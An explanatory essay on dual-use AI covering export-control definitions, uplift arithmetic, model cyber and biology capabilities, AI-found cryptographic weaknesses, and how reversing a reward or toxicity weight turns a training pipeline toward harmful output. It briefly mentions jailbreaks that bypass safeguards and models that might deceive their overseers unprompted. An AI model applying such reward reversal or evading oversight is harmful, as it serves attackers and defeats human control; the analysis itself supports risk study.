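# Dual-use AI: why general capable systems can be turned to malicious ends, and what developers do about it

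## What dual use means, and the argument in outline

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term began with goods that armies and civilians both want, such as nuclear equipment, and spread to research on dangerous viruses. Since the late 2010s, researchers and governments have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model can find security holes in a program both for the people who maintain it and for people who want to break in.

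Malicious use, or misuse, means using an AI system with the intention of doing harm. It does not include accidents or other unintended harms. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology research, defines dual use just as narrowly, as the malicious reuse of work made without harmful intent. This definition excludes tools whose main purpose is harmful from the start.

### Two senses of the term

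The older sense of "dual use" comes from export control, where the two uses are civilian and military. The US Export Administration Regulations apply the term to items that have civil applications as well as terrorist, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. The European Union's definition, as given in EUR-Lex's summary of *dual use export controls*, refers only to civil and military purposes and explicitly includes software. Once a government lists an item, exporters need a licence to ship it abroad. The best-known international list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which evolved from a Cold War export-control body, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*.

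Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found no use of the exact term "dual use" before 1993, when it appeared in a text on weapons of mass destruction. The idea is much older. Medieval bowmen, for example, used their bows for both hunting and war. But Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) trace serious attention to the idea back to nuclear energy and atomic weapons in the 1950s.

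The broader sense of dual use, covering beneficial and harmful uses, comes mostly from biology. In 2001 someone mailed letters laced with anthrax to US senators and media figures; 22 people fell ill and five died. In 2004 the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It notes the arms-control meaning, then describes a different worry, that the techniques behind new vaccines and medicines could also serve bioterrorism. A published paper may be enough to enable this, even if nobody exports a machine. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* treats the report as marking a shift in official concern from technologies to research itself. US government advisers on biosecurity also defined a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". Their definition, quoted in *Prevention of the Development or Use of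 Biological Weapons*, covers life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences.

The two senses overlap, but some uses fit only one. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens point out that a brain scanner that helps doctors assess soldiers for blast injuries is military but harms nobody. Fraud, on the other hand, is harmful without being military. *The limits of dual use* calls the term misleading because the boundary between civilian and military domains has blurred. Writers on AI have used both senses, sometimes together. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey of the subject, calls AI "a dual-use area of technology" because people can put it to civilian and military uses "and more broadly, toward beneficial and harmful ends". The broader sense is the relevant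 one when the users are criminals or terrorists.

### From a hammer to a language model

Read literally, the broader sense covers almost everything, including ordinary household tools. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They propose to reserve the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, would consider whether anyone is actually able and willing to use a technology for bad ends, rather than whether misuse is merely possible.

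Both proposals are about amounts, so it helps to write the amounts down. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, quotes the usual formula, from the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid: multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. That alone cannot separate a hammer from a serious concern, because people do commit murder with hammers. What matters is the probability that the item *adds*. A crude version, which treats all attackers as alike, is

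$$D = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times H$$

where $D$ is the danger that the item adds, $N$ is the number of people with harmful intent who can get hold of it, $p_1$ is each one's chance of success with the item, $p_0$ is the chance with whatever else is available, and $H$ is the severity of the harm. In discussions of AI the difference $p_1 - p_0$ goes by the name of uplift: how much a system raises a person's chance of achieving a harmful aim above what other available means would give. Ease of copying enters through $N$. Nobody can fill in these numbers for AI with any precision, but they show why four things that all count as dual-use on paper deserve such different treatment.

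A hammer gives an attacker almost no uplift, since a stone or a pipe would do, and the harm is limited to a few victims. No plausible value of $N$ makes the misuse of hammers a problem that manufacturers need to address.

Uranium enrichment is near the opposite extreme. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need a modest share and bombs need a high one, but the same centrifuges can produce either. Severity is enormous, and so is uplift for a state that wants a bomb and has no other source of material. But $N$ is tiny, because the plant is large, expensive and hard to build without specialised parts. Governments can therefore control the equipment itself. RPI's *Identifying Items Controlled by EAR*, a university's guide to the US export rules, includes enrichment equipment among its examples.

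The standard pathogen case is an Australian experiment on mousepox. According to the National Research Council, the researchers wanted a contagious contraceptive to control wild mice. They gave the virus a gene that affects the immune system, hoping to turn the animals' immune response against their own fertilised eggs. The altered virus was far more lethal than the original. It killed 60 percent of infected mice from a genetically resistant strain, and it also killed vaccinated mice that had been completely protected against the original virus. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics said the paper, published in February 2001, gave terrorists a blueprint.

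The committee disagreed, largely on grounds of uplift. Other laboratories had already published the technique, and earlier work with a related virus had pointed to the result, so the paper contained little technical information that biologists did not already have. Publication also told defenders what to watch for and suggested treatments. The committee was blunter about a second experiment, in which researchers assembled poliovirus from chemically synthesised pieces of DNA, judging that the method was laborious and offered a terrorist no technical advantage. Research can therefore involve high severity but provide almost no uplift. The committee worried more about the field as a whole. It thought it "futile" to imagine that anyone could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens and biotechnologies the way states restrict fissile material, because the knowledge and equipment had already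 spread around the world.

A language model shares features with all of these. Most of the harm people could do with it is on the scale of the hammer, such as an insulting letter or a clumsy scam, but some may be more serious. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cites outside evaluations that found the most advanced models highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. $N$ is potentially very large, since a model is a computer file and a copy costs almost nothing. Uplift is the disputed term, and it varies by task and by person.

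Language models also differ in kind from the mousepox paper, which reported one result, and from an enrichment plant, which does one thing. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe language models as a "generalist technology" whose outputs range across contexts, and argue that the potential for misuse is always present in the model, even when the user is unaware of it. No one can review everything a model might be asked to write the way a committee can review a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Evans anticipated a similar change in synthetic biology, where standard parts and simpler methods let people with less training do more, so that the potential for misuse belongs to the whole field rather than to particular experiments.

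Evans also objects to how the arithmetic treats benefits. Virus research needs vaccine makers, regulators, clinics and health authorities to turn it into better health, and if one of them fails, the benefit may never arrive, while an attacker may not need such cooperation. People weighing risks against benefits also tend to overrate benefits that are close to them, which Evans sees as a reason not to leave the judgement to scientists or any other single group. A company that assesses the risks of its own product seems open to the same bias.

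### How a model is made and offered

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists the ingredients of a model as data, algorithms and computing power. A developer's training infrastructure is the chips, data, code and training methods it uses to make a model and shape its behaviour. The model itself is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.

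Pre-training, the first and largest stage, sets most of them. The developer collects an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. A program takes a passage from it and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Training thus reduces the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the next piece of text and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model predicts text well. To do that across chemistry papers, source code and private letters, it has had to learn a good deal about chemistry, programming and people. Developers choose the text but do not specify the skills the model learns from it. The result is general capability, meaning skill that carries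 over to many tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained the model to do.

A model fresh from pre-training continues text and makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, on human or automated ratings of its replies, and on tasks where a program can check the result. The model also learns to refuse certain requests at this stage. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It is far cheaper than pre-training, so many people who could never build a model from scratch can afford it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point to Alpaca, which Stanford researchers produced this way and called "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce".

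Developers then offer the model in one of two ways, and the choice matters a great deal for misuse. In the first, the weights stay on the company's servers, and people reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (an API) that lets other firms build products on it. The company can inspect every request, block it or close the account. In the second, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware and fine-tune it as they please, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The Centre for Future Generations notes that AI chips are physical goods that governments can trace, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share. Uranium enrichment differs because both the plant and its product can be guarded.

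A safeguard is anything a developer does to make malicious use of its model harder, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or checking who its customers are. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail.

### The US definition of 2023

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, notes that AI has no standard definition of a dual-use capability. It draws on the most influential official attempt to define one, *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

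The order defines a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (the text itself supplies the right answers, as in next-word prediction). It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, another word for weights, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of the danger:

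- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition covers two problems that call for partly different remedies. The first is the familiar one of a malicious user with a capable tool, as in weapons development and cyberattacks. The second is a model evading human control, which could happen without a malicious user, since a model might deceive the people in charge of it without anyone telling it to.

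The definition also covers dangerous capabilities that a little fine-tuning would uncover, since a model qualifies if it exhibits the dangerous performance "or could be easily modified to exhibit" it. Models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the unsafe uses, so a company could not take its model out of the category by training it to refuse. This seems right, because what a model can do is separate from what its developer lets people do with it, and the developer's restrictions can fail overnight if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights.

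The size threshold has held up less well. The drafters had a reason to use it, since parameters are easier to count than dangerous skills, but Alpaca and its successors showed that small models can have useful abilities. The order also didn't specify how much a model must lower a barrier for the change to be "substantial", which is again the question of uplift.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) told officials to review all agency actions taken under it. In May 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, still had the revoked order's definition word for word in its glossary entry *dual-use foundation model*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets Trump's June 2026 order as treating advanced models as potential dual-use tools.

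### The argument

Calling AI dual-use only describes it. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the label is not enough to determine whether anyone acts wrongly, because that depends on who uses the technology, for what and in which circumstances. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, likewise distinguishes knowledge that has good and bad uses from a dual-use *problem*. Someone faces that problem only when they have a decision to make and the risk of bad use is high enough to put in doubt whether they may go ahead. A demand on AI developers therefore needs a further argument, which runs roughly as follows.

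1. The skills that make an AI system useful also serve harmful ends, and for the most part nobody can separate the two.
2. The machinery that trains a system will train it towards any goal, including a harmful one.
3. Malicious users gain something from such a system that they could not easily get elsewhere.
4. The developer is well placed to prevent this.

Conclusion: people will turn such systems to malicious ends unless developers intervene.

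Premise 1 is about the finished model. If developers could remove the harmful skills and keep the useful ones, they would do it once, before release, and most of the difficulty would disappear. Premise 2 is about how models are made. It covers people who can fine-tune a model, or train their own, for a purpose the original makers would reject. Refusals would not stop these people. A critic could accept both premises and still be unconcerned, as most people are about hammers, so much of the dispute is about premise 3. The mousepox committee accepted that the research had harmful uses but still approved of publication because it thought attackers would learn almost nothing new.

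These three premises, plus the safe assumption that some people with access to AI wish others harm, are enough to predict misuse. They don't establish how severe it will be, and a conclusion that covered only petty fraud would be true but not very interesting. Premise 4 explains why the conclusion is about developers rather than the police, the makers of laboratory equipment or the people who patch software. It also depends more than the other premises on how a company offers its model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers sees every request, while one that has published the weights sees none, so it may already be too late for the second developer to meet the condition that follows "unless" in the conclusion.

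The argument doesn't establish that intervention works, since even the developer best placed to prevent misuse may still fail. FAR.AI found in its tests that safeguards vary greatly by company and by field. Some are hardened, while others can be bypassed quickly and cheaply with a jailbreak, so an attacker who is refused by one model could try another.

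## General capability: why the same skill serves opposite ends

Premise 1 was that an AI system's useful and harmful skills are mostly inseparable. This is because of how models learn and what harmful tasks involve.

Suppose a web forum thread contains forty lines of code, a complaint that the program crashes, and a reply that begins "The problem is". To predict the next words well, a model has to work out what is wrong with the code, although nobody labelled the thread as a debugging lesson. The training text contains a vast number of such threads, along with proofs, laboratory protocols and legal judgments, and much of what helps with one, such as noticing that two statements conflict, helps with the others. Because a model has a limited number of weights, a method that works everywhere usually reduces error more than a separate trick for each subject, which is probably why skills carry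 over from one task to another.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in general capability increasingly come from post-training, and that models have improved most in mathematics, coding and working autonomously. But skill in one area doesn't always carry over to another. The report describes systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and still struggled to count the objects in a picture. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's general ability which harmful skills it has picked up, and has to test for them.

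Harmful projects consist mostly of ordinary work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes research systems that divide a scientific problem into planning, literature search, coding, analysis, criticism and communication. A group trying to make a biological weapon would need nearly all of these, as would a group trying to make a vaccine.

Let $H$ be the set of skills that a harmful task uses and $U$ the set that useful work uses. The only skills in $H$ that a developer can remove without hurting useful work are those outside $U$. If there are none, removing any skill in $H$ makes the system less useful. If even one of them is essential to the harmful task, removing it is enough to prevent that task, however much $H$ and $U$ overlap. The premise that harmful and useful skills cannot be separated therefore requires every skill essential to the harmful task to be in $U$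 as well, which a large overlap does not guarantee.

### Software security

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that someone could abuse, and an exploit is the code or input that abuses it. People who want to repair a program and people who want to break into it both start by finding a vulnerability.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong security skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested it. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and run the program to check its guesses. The model found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and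 every major web browser.

One of the bugs it found, since repaired, had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data it has sent that the receiving computer has not yet acknowledged. Its code checked the end of each acknowledged stretch but not the start, which was normally harmless. However, computers store these positions as numbers that wrap around, like a car's odometer, so a start position far enough from the real data could satisfy two conditions that should never hold together. The system then tried to write to an invalid memory address and crashed. The bug was hard to find because it required combining three ideas that are each taught to undergraduates: how computers acknowledge data, how they store numbers, and what happens to a list when a program deletes its only item.

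Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot check what went into the training, but the account is easy to believe because someone who reads code closely enough to repair it already has most of the skills a security researcher needs.

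The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. It found that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. But according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

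### A viral shell

In the biology case, the step from beneficial to harmful use is longer. Adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) do not cause disease, and gene therapists use their outer shells to carry DNA into patients' cells. Changing the shell can make it a better carrier, but some changes stop it from assembling. Dyno Therapeutics, which works on such shells, supplied 1,000 unpublished sequences for altered shells, and Anthropic asked its models to estimate the probability that each shell would assemble.

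In June 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The company reported at the launch that its Mythos-class models had beaten specialised protein models using biological reasoning alone, without explicit training for the task. It added that the same capability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

Anthropic describes the test more fully in the system card, a long document of test results that accompanied the model. The models saw no sequences with known answers from the test set, had no internet access and could submit their predictions only once. The score was

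$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-})$$

where $s_{+}$ is the probability that the model gave to a randomly chosen sequence that does assemble and $s_{-}$ the probability it gave to one that does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The standard to beat was ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences instead of human language.

Every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat ESM-2, so the skill is not limited to one exceptional model. But Anthropic applied ESM-2 in what it calls a naive way, and a specialist could presumably have got more out of it. There was also no human score for comparison. Assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so Anthropic treats success as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to predict how new viral shells will behave.

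In one variation, Anthropic gave the models public data on a different type of AAV, which could mislead them. Several earlier models then did worse than they had by reasoning alone or than ESM-2 did, while Mythos 5's performance held steady. Anthropic interprets this as better scientific judgement. If so, the skill would be especially hard to remove, since knowing when to distrust a dataset matters in every science.

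### Weaknesses in cryptography

Much internet encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, but nobody has proved that they are. Pimpale argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that AI systems that do mathematics might therefore break public-key encryption, the kind that protects messaging and web browsing.

By then Mythos Preview had made progress on easier targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) covers two of them. One was HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, the model found and verified an attack based on a symmetry that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key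 from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme. Leiden University, whose staff helped design HAWK, describes the discovery in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

The other target was AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in a weakened form with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The model made the best known attack on this version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still far too slow to use. The person who guided the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and the people who checked the AES result spent several hundred hours learning enough to do so. Anthropic attributes both results to the same capabilities that let models solve open problems in pure mathematics.

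A more serious case came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Three days before the announcement, US agencies had said that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

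Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence on December 3 that AI had cracked modern encryption. The later announcement is compatible with this because, as the HAWK case shows, an attack can be a large mathematical advance and still leave most keys out of reach. However, outsiders can't tell how much safety margin is left because the companies have not named the algorithms.

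Cryptography is the clearest case of one skill serving opposite ends, because protecting a cipher and attacking it involve the same work. Cryptographers come to trust a cipher by trying to break it and failing. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that this stress-testing strengthens cryptography. Whether a successful attack does good or harm depends on whether the person who finds it goes to the government, as the two companies did, or keeps quiet, as a thief would.

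### Two people, one request

Two people might send a model the same public source code and the same request, "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." (Anthropic's testers used essentially this prompt.) One maintains the program, which hospitals use to store records, and the other plans to extort money from those hospitals. The model receives identical text, so its answers differ only by chance. Training it to refuse does not help it tell the two people apart, because any rule based only on the text must treat them alike.

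Bayes' rule shows how much the text can contribute. If $x$ is the request, $A$ means that the sender is an attacker and $D$ that the sender is a defender, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(D \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid D)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(D)}$$

The last fraction is the odds that the sender is an attacker before anyone reads the request. The one before it compares how likely an attacker and an honest person are to write those words. If they are equally likely, that fraction is 1 and reading the request doesn't change the odds. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is an attacker. Refusing the request turns away 999 honest people for every attacker, and answering it helps the attacker too. A more intelligent reader would do no better, because nothing in the words indicates which kind of person sent them.

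Requests often contain clues to their purpose, but these expose careless attackers more often than competent ones. A request for a ransom note addressed to a particular hospital is rarely innocent, for example, but a careful attacker can leave that part out or ask for the harmless-looking pieces of a project one at a time. An honest maintainer could add an explanation, such as "I look after this library", but an attacker could copy it.

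Content alone cannot reveal intent, so a developer that wants to treat the two people differently needs information from outside the request, such as who the sender is or what else the account has done. Anthropic made a similar point in June, saying that queries that are beneficial coming from security professionals and biologists could be dangerous coming from malicious actors.

A developer may be right to refuse a request even when it cannot tell whether the person asking is malicious. If the worst plausible use of the answer would kill thousands of people, that risk can justify refusing even though almost everyone who asks is honest.

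### How separable the skills are

Fields differ in how easily dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. Almost nobody outside weapons programmes and a few defence laboratories needs a detailed production route for a nerve agent. A model without that knowledge could still teach chemistry and help to design medicines, so a developer might remove it from the training data without making the model much less useful. In software security, attackers want the same knowledge that the profession uses every day. A model that could not recognise a memory error, for example, would be a poor programmer. Separation is even harder in mathematics, because code-breaking uses no separate algebra that a developer could leave out.

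Biology is somewhere in between, and its position seems to be changing. For a long time Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In June 2026 it said it was no longer certain this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. It kept most biology and chemistry requests from reaching Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use. When models could do little more than recall published work, the dangerous part of biology was something like a list of facts. Withholding those facts probably accomplishes less once a model can reason about sequences it has never seen. So how easily the dangerous part of a field can be separated from the rest depends on the strength of the model as well as on the field.

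Software security went through a similar change, and quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as distinct capabilities, both of which an attacker needs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws, but when Carlini and colleagues had it try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

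In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic was most concerned by the newer model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Defenders can also use working exploits to prove that flaws are real, but they could do much of their work without them. Opus 4.6 was therefore close to the model a critic of premise 1 would want, with most of the useful skill and little of the harmful one. However, this was because it was weaker, and the gap closed as general capability improved.

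Across Anthropic's recent models, scores for general and hazardous skills rise together only loosely, though they should rise together if the two were the same skill. The system card for Mythos 5 includes a test of multiple-choice virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. Opus 4.7 scored 0.50, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, Mythos Preview 0.57 and Mythos 5 0.56. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7, even though it is more capable overall.

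In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 recently patched Windows flaws and counted how many they could trigger. Opus 4.7 triggered 13, Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and Mythos Preview triggered 18. On 18 Firefox flaws, the count was 2 for the older Opus 4.5, 11 for Opus 4.8 and 14 for Mythos Preview.

A few models from one company are not enough to establish a meaningful correlation, and a difference of 0.03 may be noise. Still, the large jump to the Mythos models brought gains in both hazardous fields, while the small step between the Opus models brought a gain in only one. This suggests that a developer may have some room to improve a model without making it more dangerous in every field, though probably not much over several generations.

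### Attack and defence

This may be grounds for optimism, because the same skill also helps defenders, who far outnumber attackers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI calls AI's cyber skills dual-use and thinks they could significantly strengthen defence.

Fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software until something breaks, are a good precedent. When they first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and according to Carlini and colleagues they did. Today fuzzers are a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path "eventually", but warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

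This objection leaves premise 1 standing, and in fact relies on it. What it disputes is how much harm follows, and that depends heavily on how fast defenders can make repairs. Publishing a fix tells attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old program with the new one. If $t_e$ is the time from publication until an attacker has a working exploit and $t_i$ the time until a given machine installs the fix, that machine is exposed for

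$$\max(0,\; t_i - t_e)$$

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a published fix into an attack. WannaCry, in 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 published Firefox fixes, it produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The Firefox release that repaired the first of those flaws came out 18 days after the fix became public. These times understate the work of a real attack, which involves further steps, because the researchers tested the browser's JavaScript engine on its own. Even so, the time needed to build an exploit ($t_e$) has fallen much further than the time needed to install a fix ($t_i$). AI can help write a fix, but it cannot make a hospital restart its equipment outside a maintenance window. Xiao and colleagues expect medical devices and industrial control systems,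 which are slow to patch, to become even more exposed.

The number of flaws also matters because an attacker often needs only one way in. If a defender has 100 flaws to repair and a 99 percent chance of repairing each in time, the chance of repairing them all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. But one fix by a maintainer can permanently remove a flaw from a widely used program for everyone who runs it. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, the number of flaws should eventually fall. That was still a distant prospect in April 2026, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, largely because people were checking the reports before passing them on.

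Defenders do better if they get access first, which is why Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers. The head start helps only to the extent that defenders finish their repairs before attackers have a comparable model. The cryptographic weaknesses pose the same problem on a larger scale. Replacements exist, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but organisations have to install them nearly everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Switching also does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

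The comparison with fuzzers is least reassuring in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. That takes many people's cooperation, which Evans pointed out an attacker may not need. Defenders could therefore be months behind even with equal access to the same skill.

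## Training infrastructure: why the same machinery can serve any goal

Premise 2 was that the machinery that trains a system can train it towards any goal, including a harmful one. Someone who controls the training can make a model that never refuses harmful requests, while someone using a jailbreak has to get around the model's refusals one request at a time.

### One algorithm, opposite goals

Developers use post-training, often reinforcement learning, to shape the kind of answers a model gives. The model writes an answer, a program or a person gives it a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

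A program can score a sum or a piece of code, but for tone or helpfulness the reward has to come from people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed a way to train a version of the language model GPT-2 on human judgements. They paid labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. Then they trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices, and used its scores to train the language model. When the language model was tuned with 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

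The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $r$ the reward. The model in training gives the answer probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the model as it was at the start gives it $\rho(y \mid x)$. The second term is a penalty for straying from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without the penalty, the model drifts into incoherent text that the reward model happens to overrate.

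This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose a customer complains, and the starting model is equally likely to write a polite reply, with reward 1, or an insulting one, with reward −1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model is polite about 98 percent of the time. Now put $-r$ in place of $r$. The same calculation gives a model that is insulting about 98 percent of the time. The chips, the code, the prompts, the human ratings and the penalty are all unchanged. The training program receives a number for each answer and has no information about what the number measures.

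Because the reward multiplies $\rho$ in the formula, an answer that the starting model would practically never write doesn't come up in training and so can't be rewarded. Reinforcement learning can gradually build a skill from rare successes, but it needs some successes to start from. Reversing the reward therefore redirects a model's existing abilities but doesn't by itself add new ones.

### The 2019 error

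Ziegler and colleagues also reversed a reward by accident, when they introduced a bug that flipped its sign while reorganising their code. The reward included a penalty for straying from natural language, so flipping the whole expression would normally produce gibberish by turning that penalty into a bonus. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, which apparently cancelled out that change. The model went on writing fluent English while pursuing the opposite of what the labellers wanted.

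The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. By rating the text honestly, the labellers pushed the model to produce more of it, and they had no way to stop the process. The researchers later suggested letting any labeller halt training, much as a Toyota worker can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

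Nobody was trying to make a bad model, so the error is good evidence that reversing a goal takes no special skill. It is weaker evidence about serious harm, because the model was small and learned to be as objectionable as possible by the labellers' standards, which is of little use to a fraudster or a terrorist. Someone who wants a particular harmful result needs a reward for that result, and reversing a reward for being helpful and polite does not provide one.

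### A drug-discovery tool in reverse

In drug discovery the reversed goal is more useful to an attacker, because software that avoids poisons has to be able to recognise them. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, had a program called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules as possible medicines. In simplified form, the program favoured a molecule $m$ according to

$$S(m) = a(m) - \lambda\, t(m)$$

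where $a$ is its predicted activity against a biological target, $t$ its predicted toxicity and $\lambda$ the weight given to toxicity. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about misuse at a conference, its scientists changed the minus to a plus, so that the program sought out toxicity, and steered it towards a known class of chemical weapon.

In less than six hours, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that met the chosen threshold. They included several known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The company published the result in 2022. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the work took some programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, told the magazine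 that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before."

The 40,000 molecules are predictions, and nobody made or tested any of them. *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a later post on the website of Urbina's colleague Sean Ekins, calls the work "incredibly preliminary" and says that the team did not look into whether the new molecules could be made. The toxicity scores may also be wrong, because the new molecules were chemically unlike the ones used to train the predictor, and predictions are least reliable that far from the training data. A program that searches for high scores will also tend to find molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates. But the program also generated real chemical weapons that were not in its training data, so at least some of the high scores were correct.

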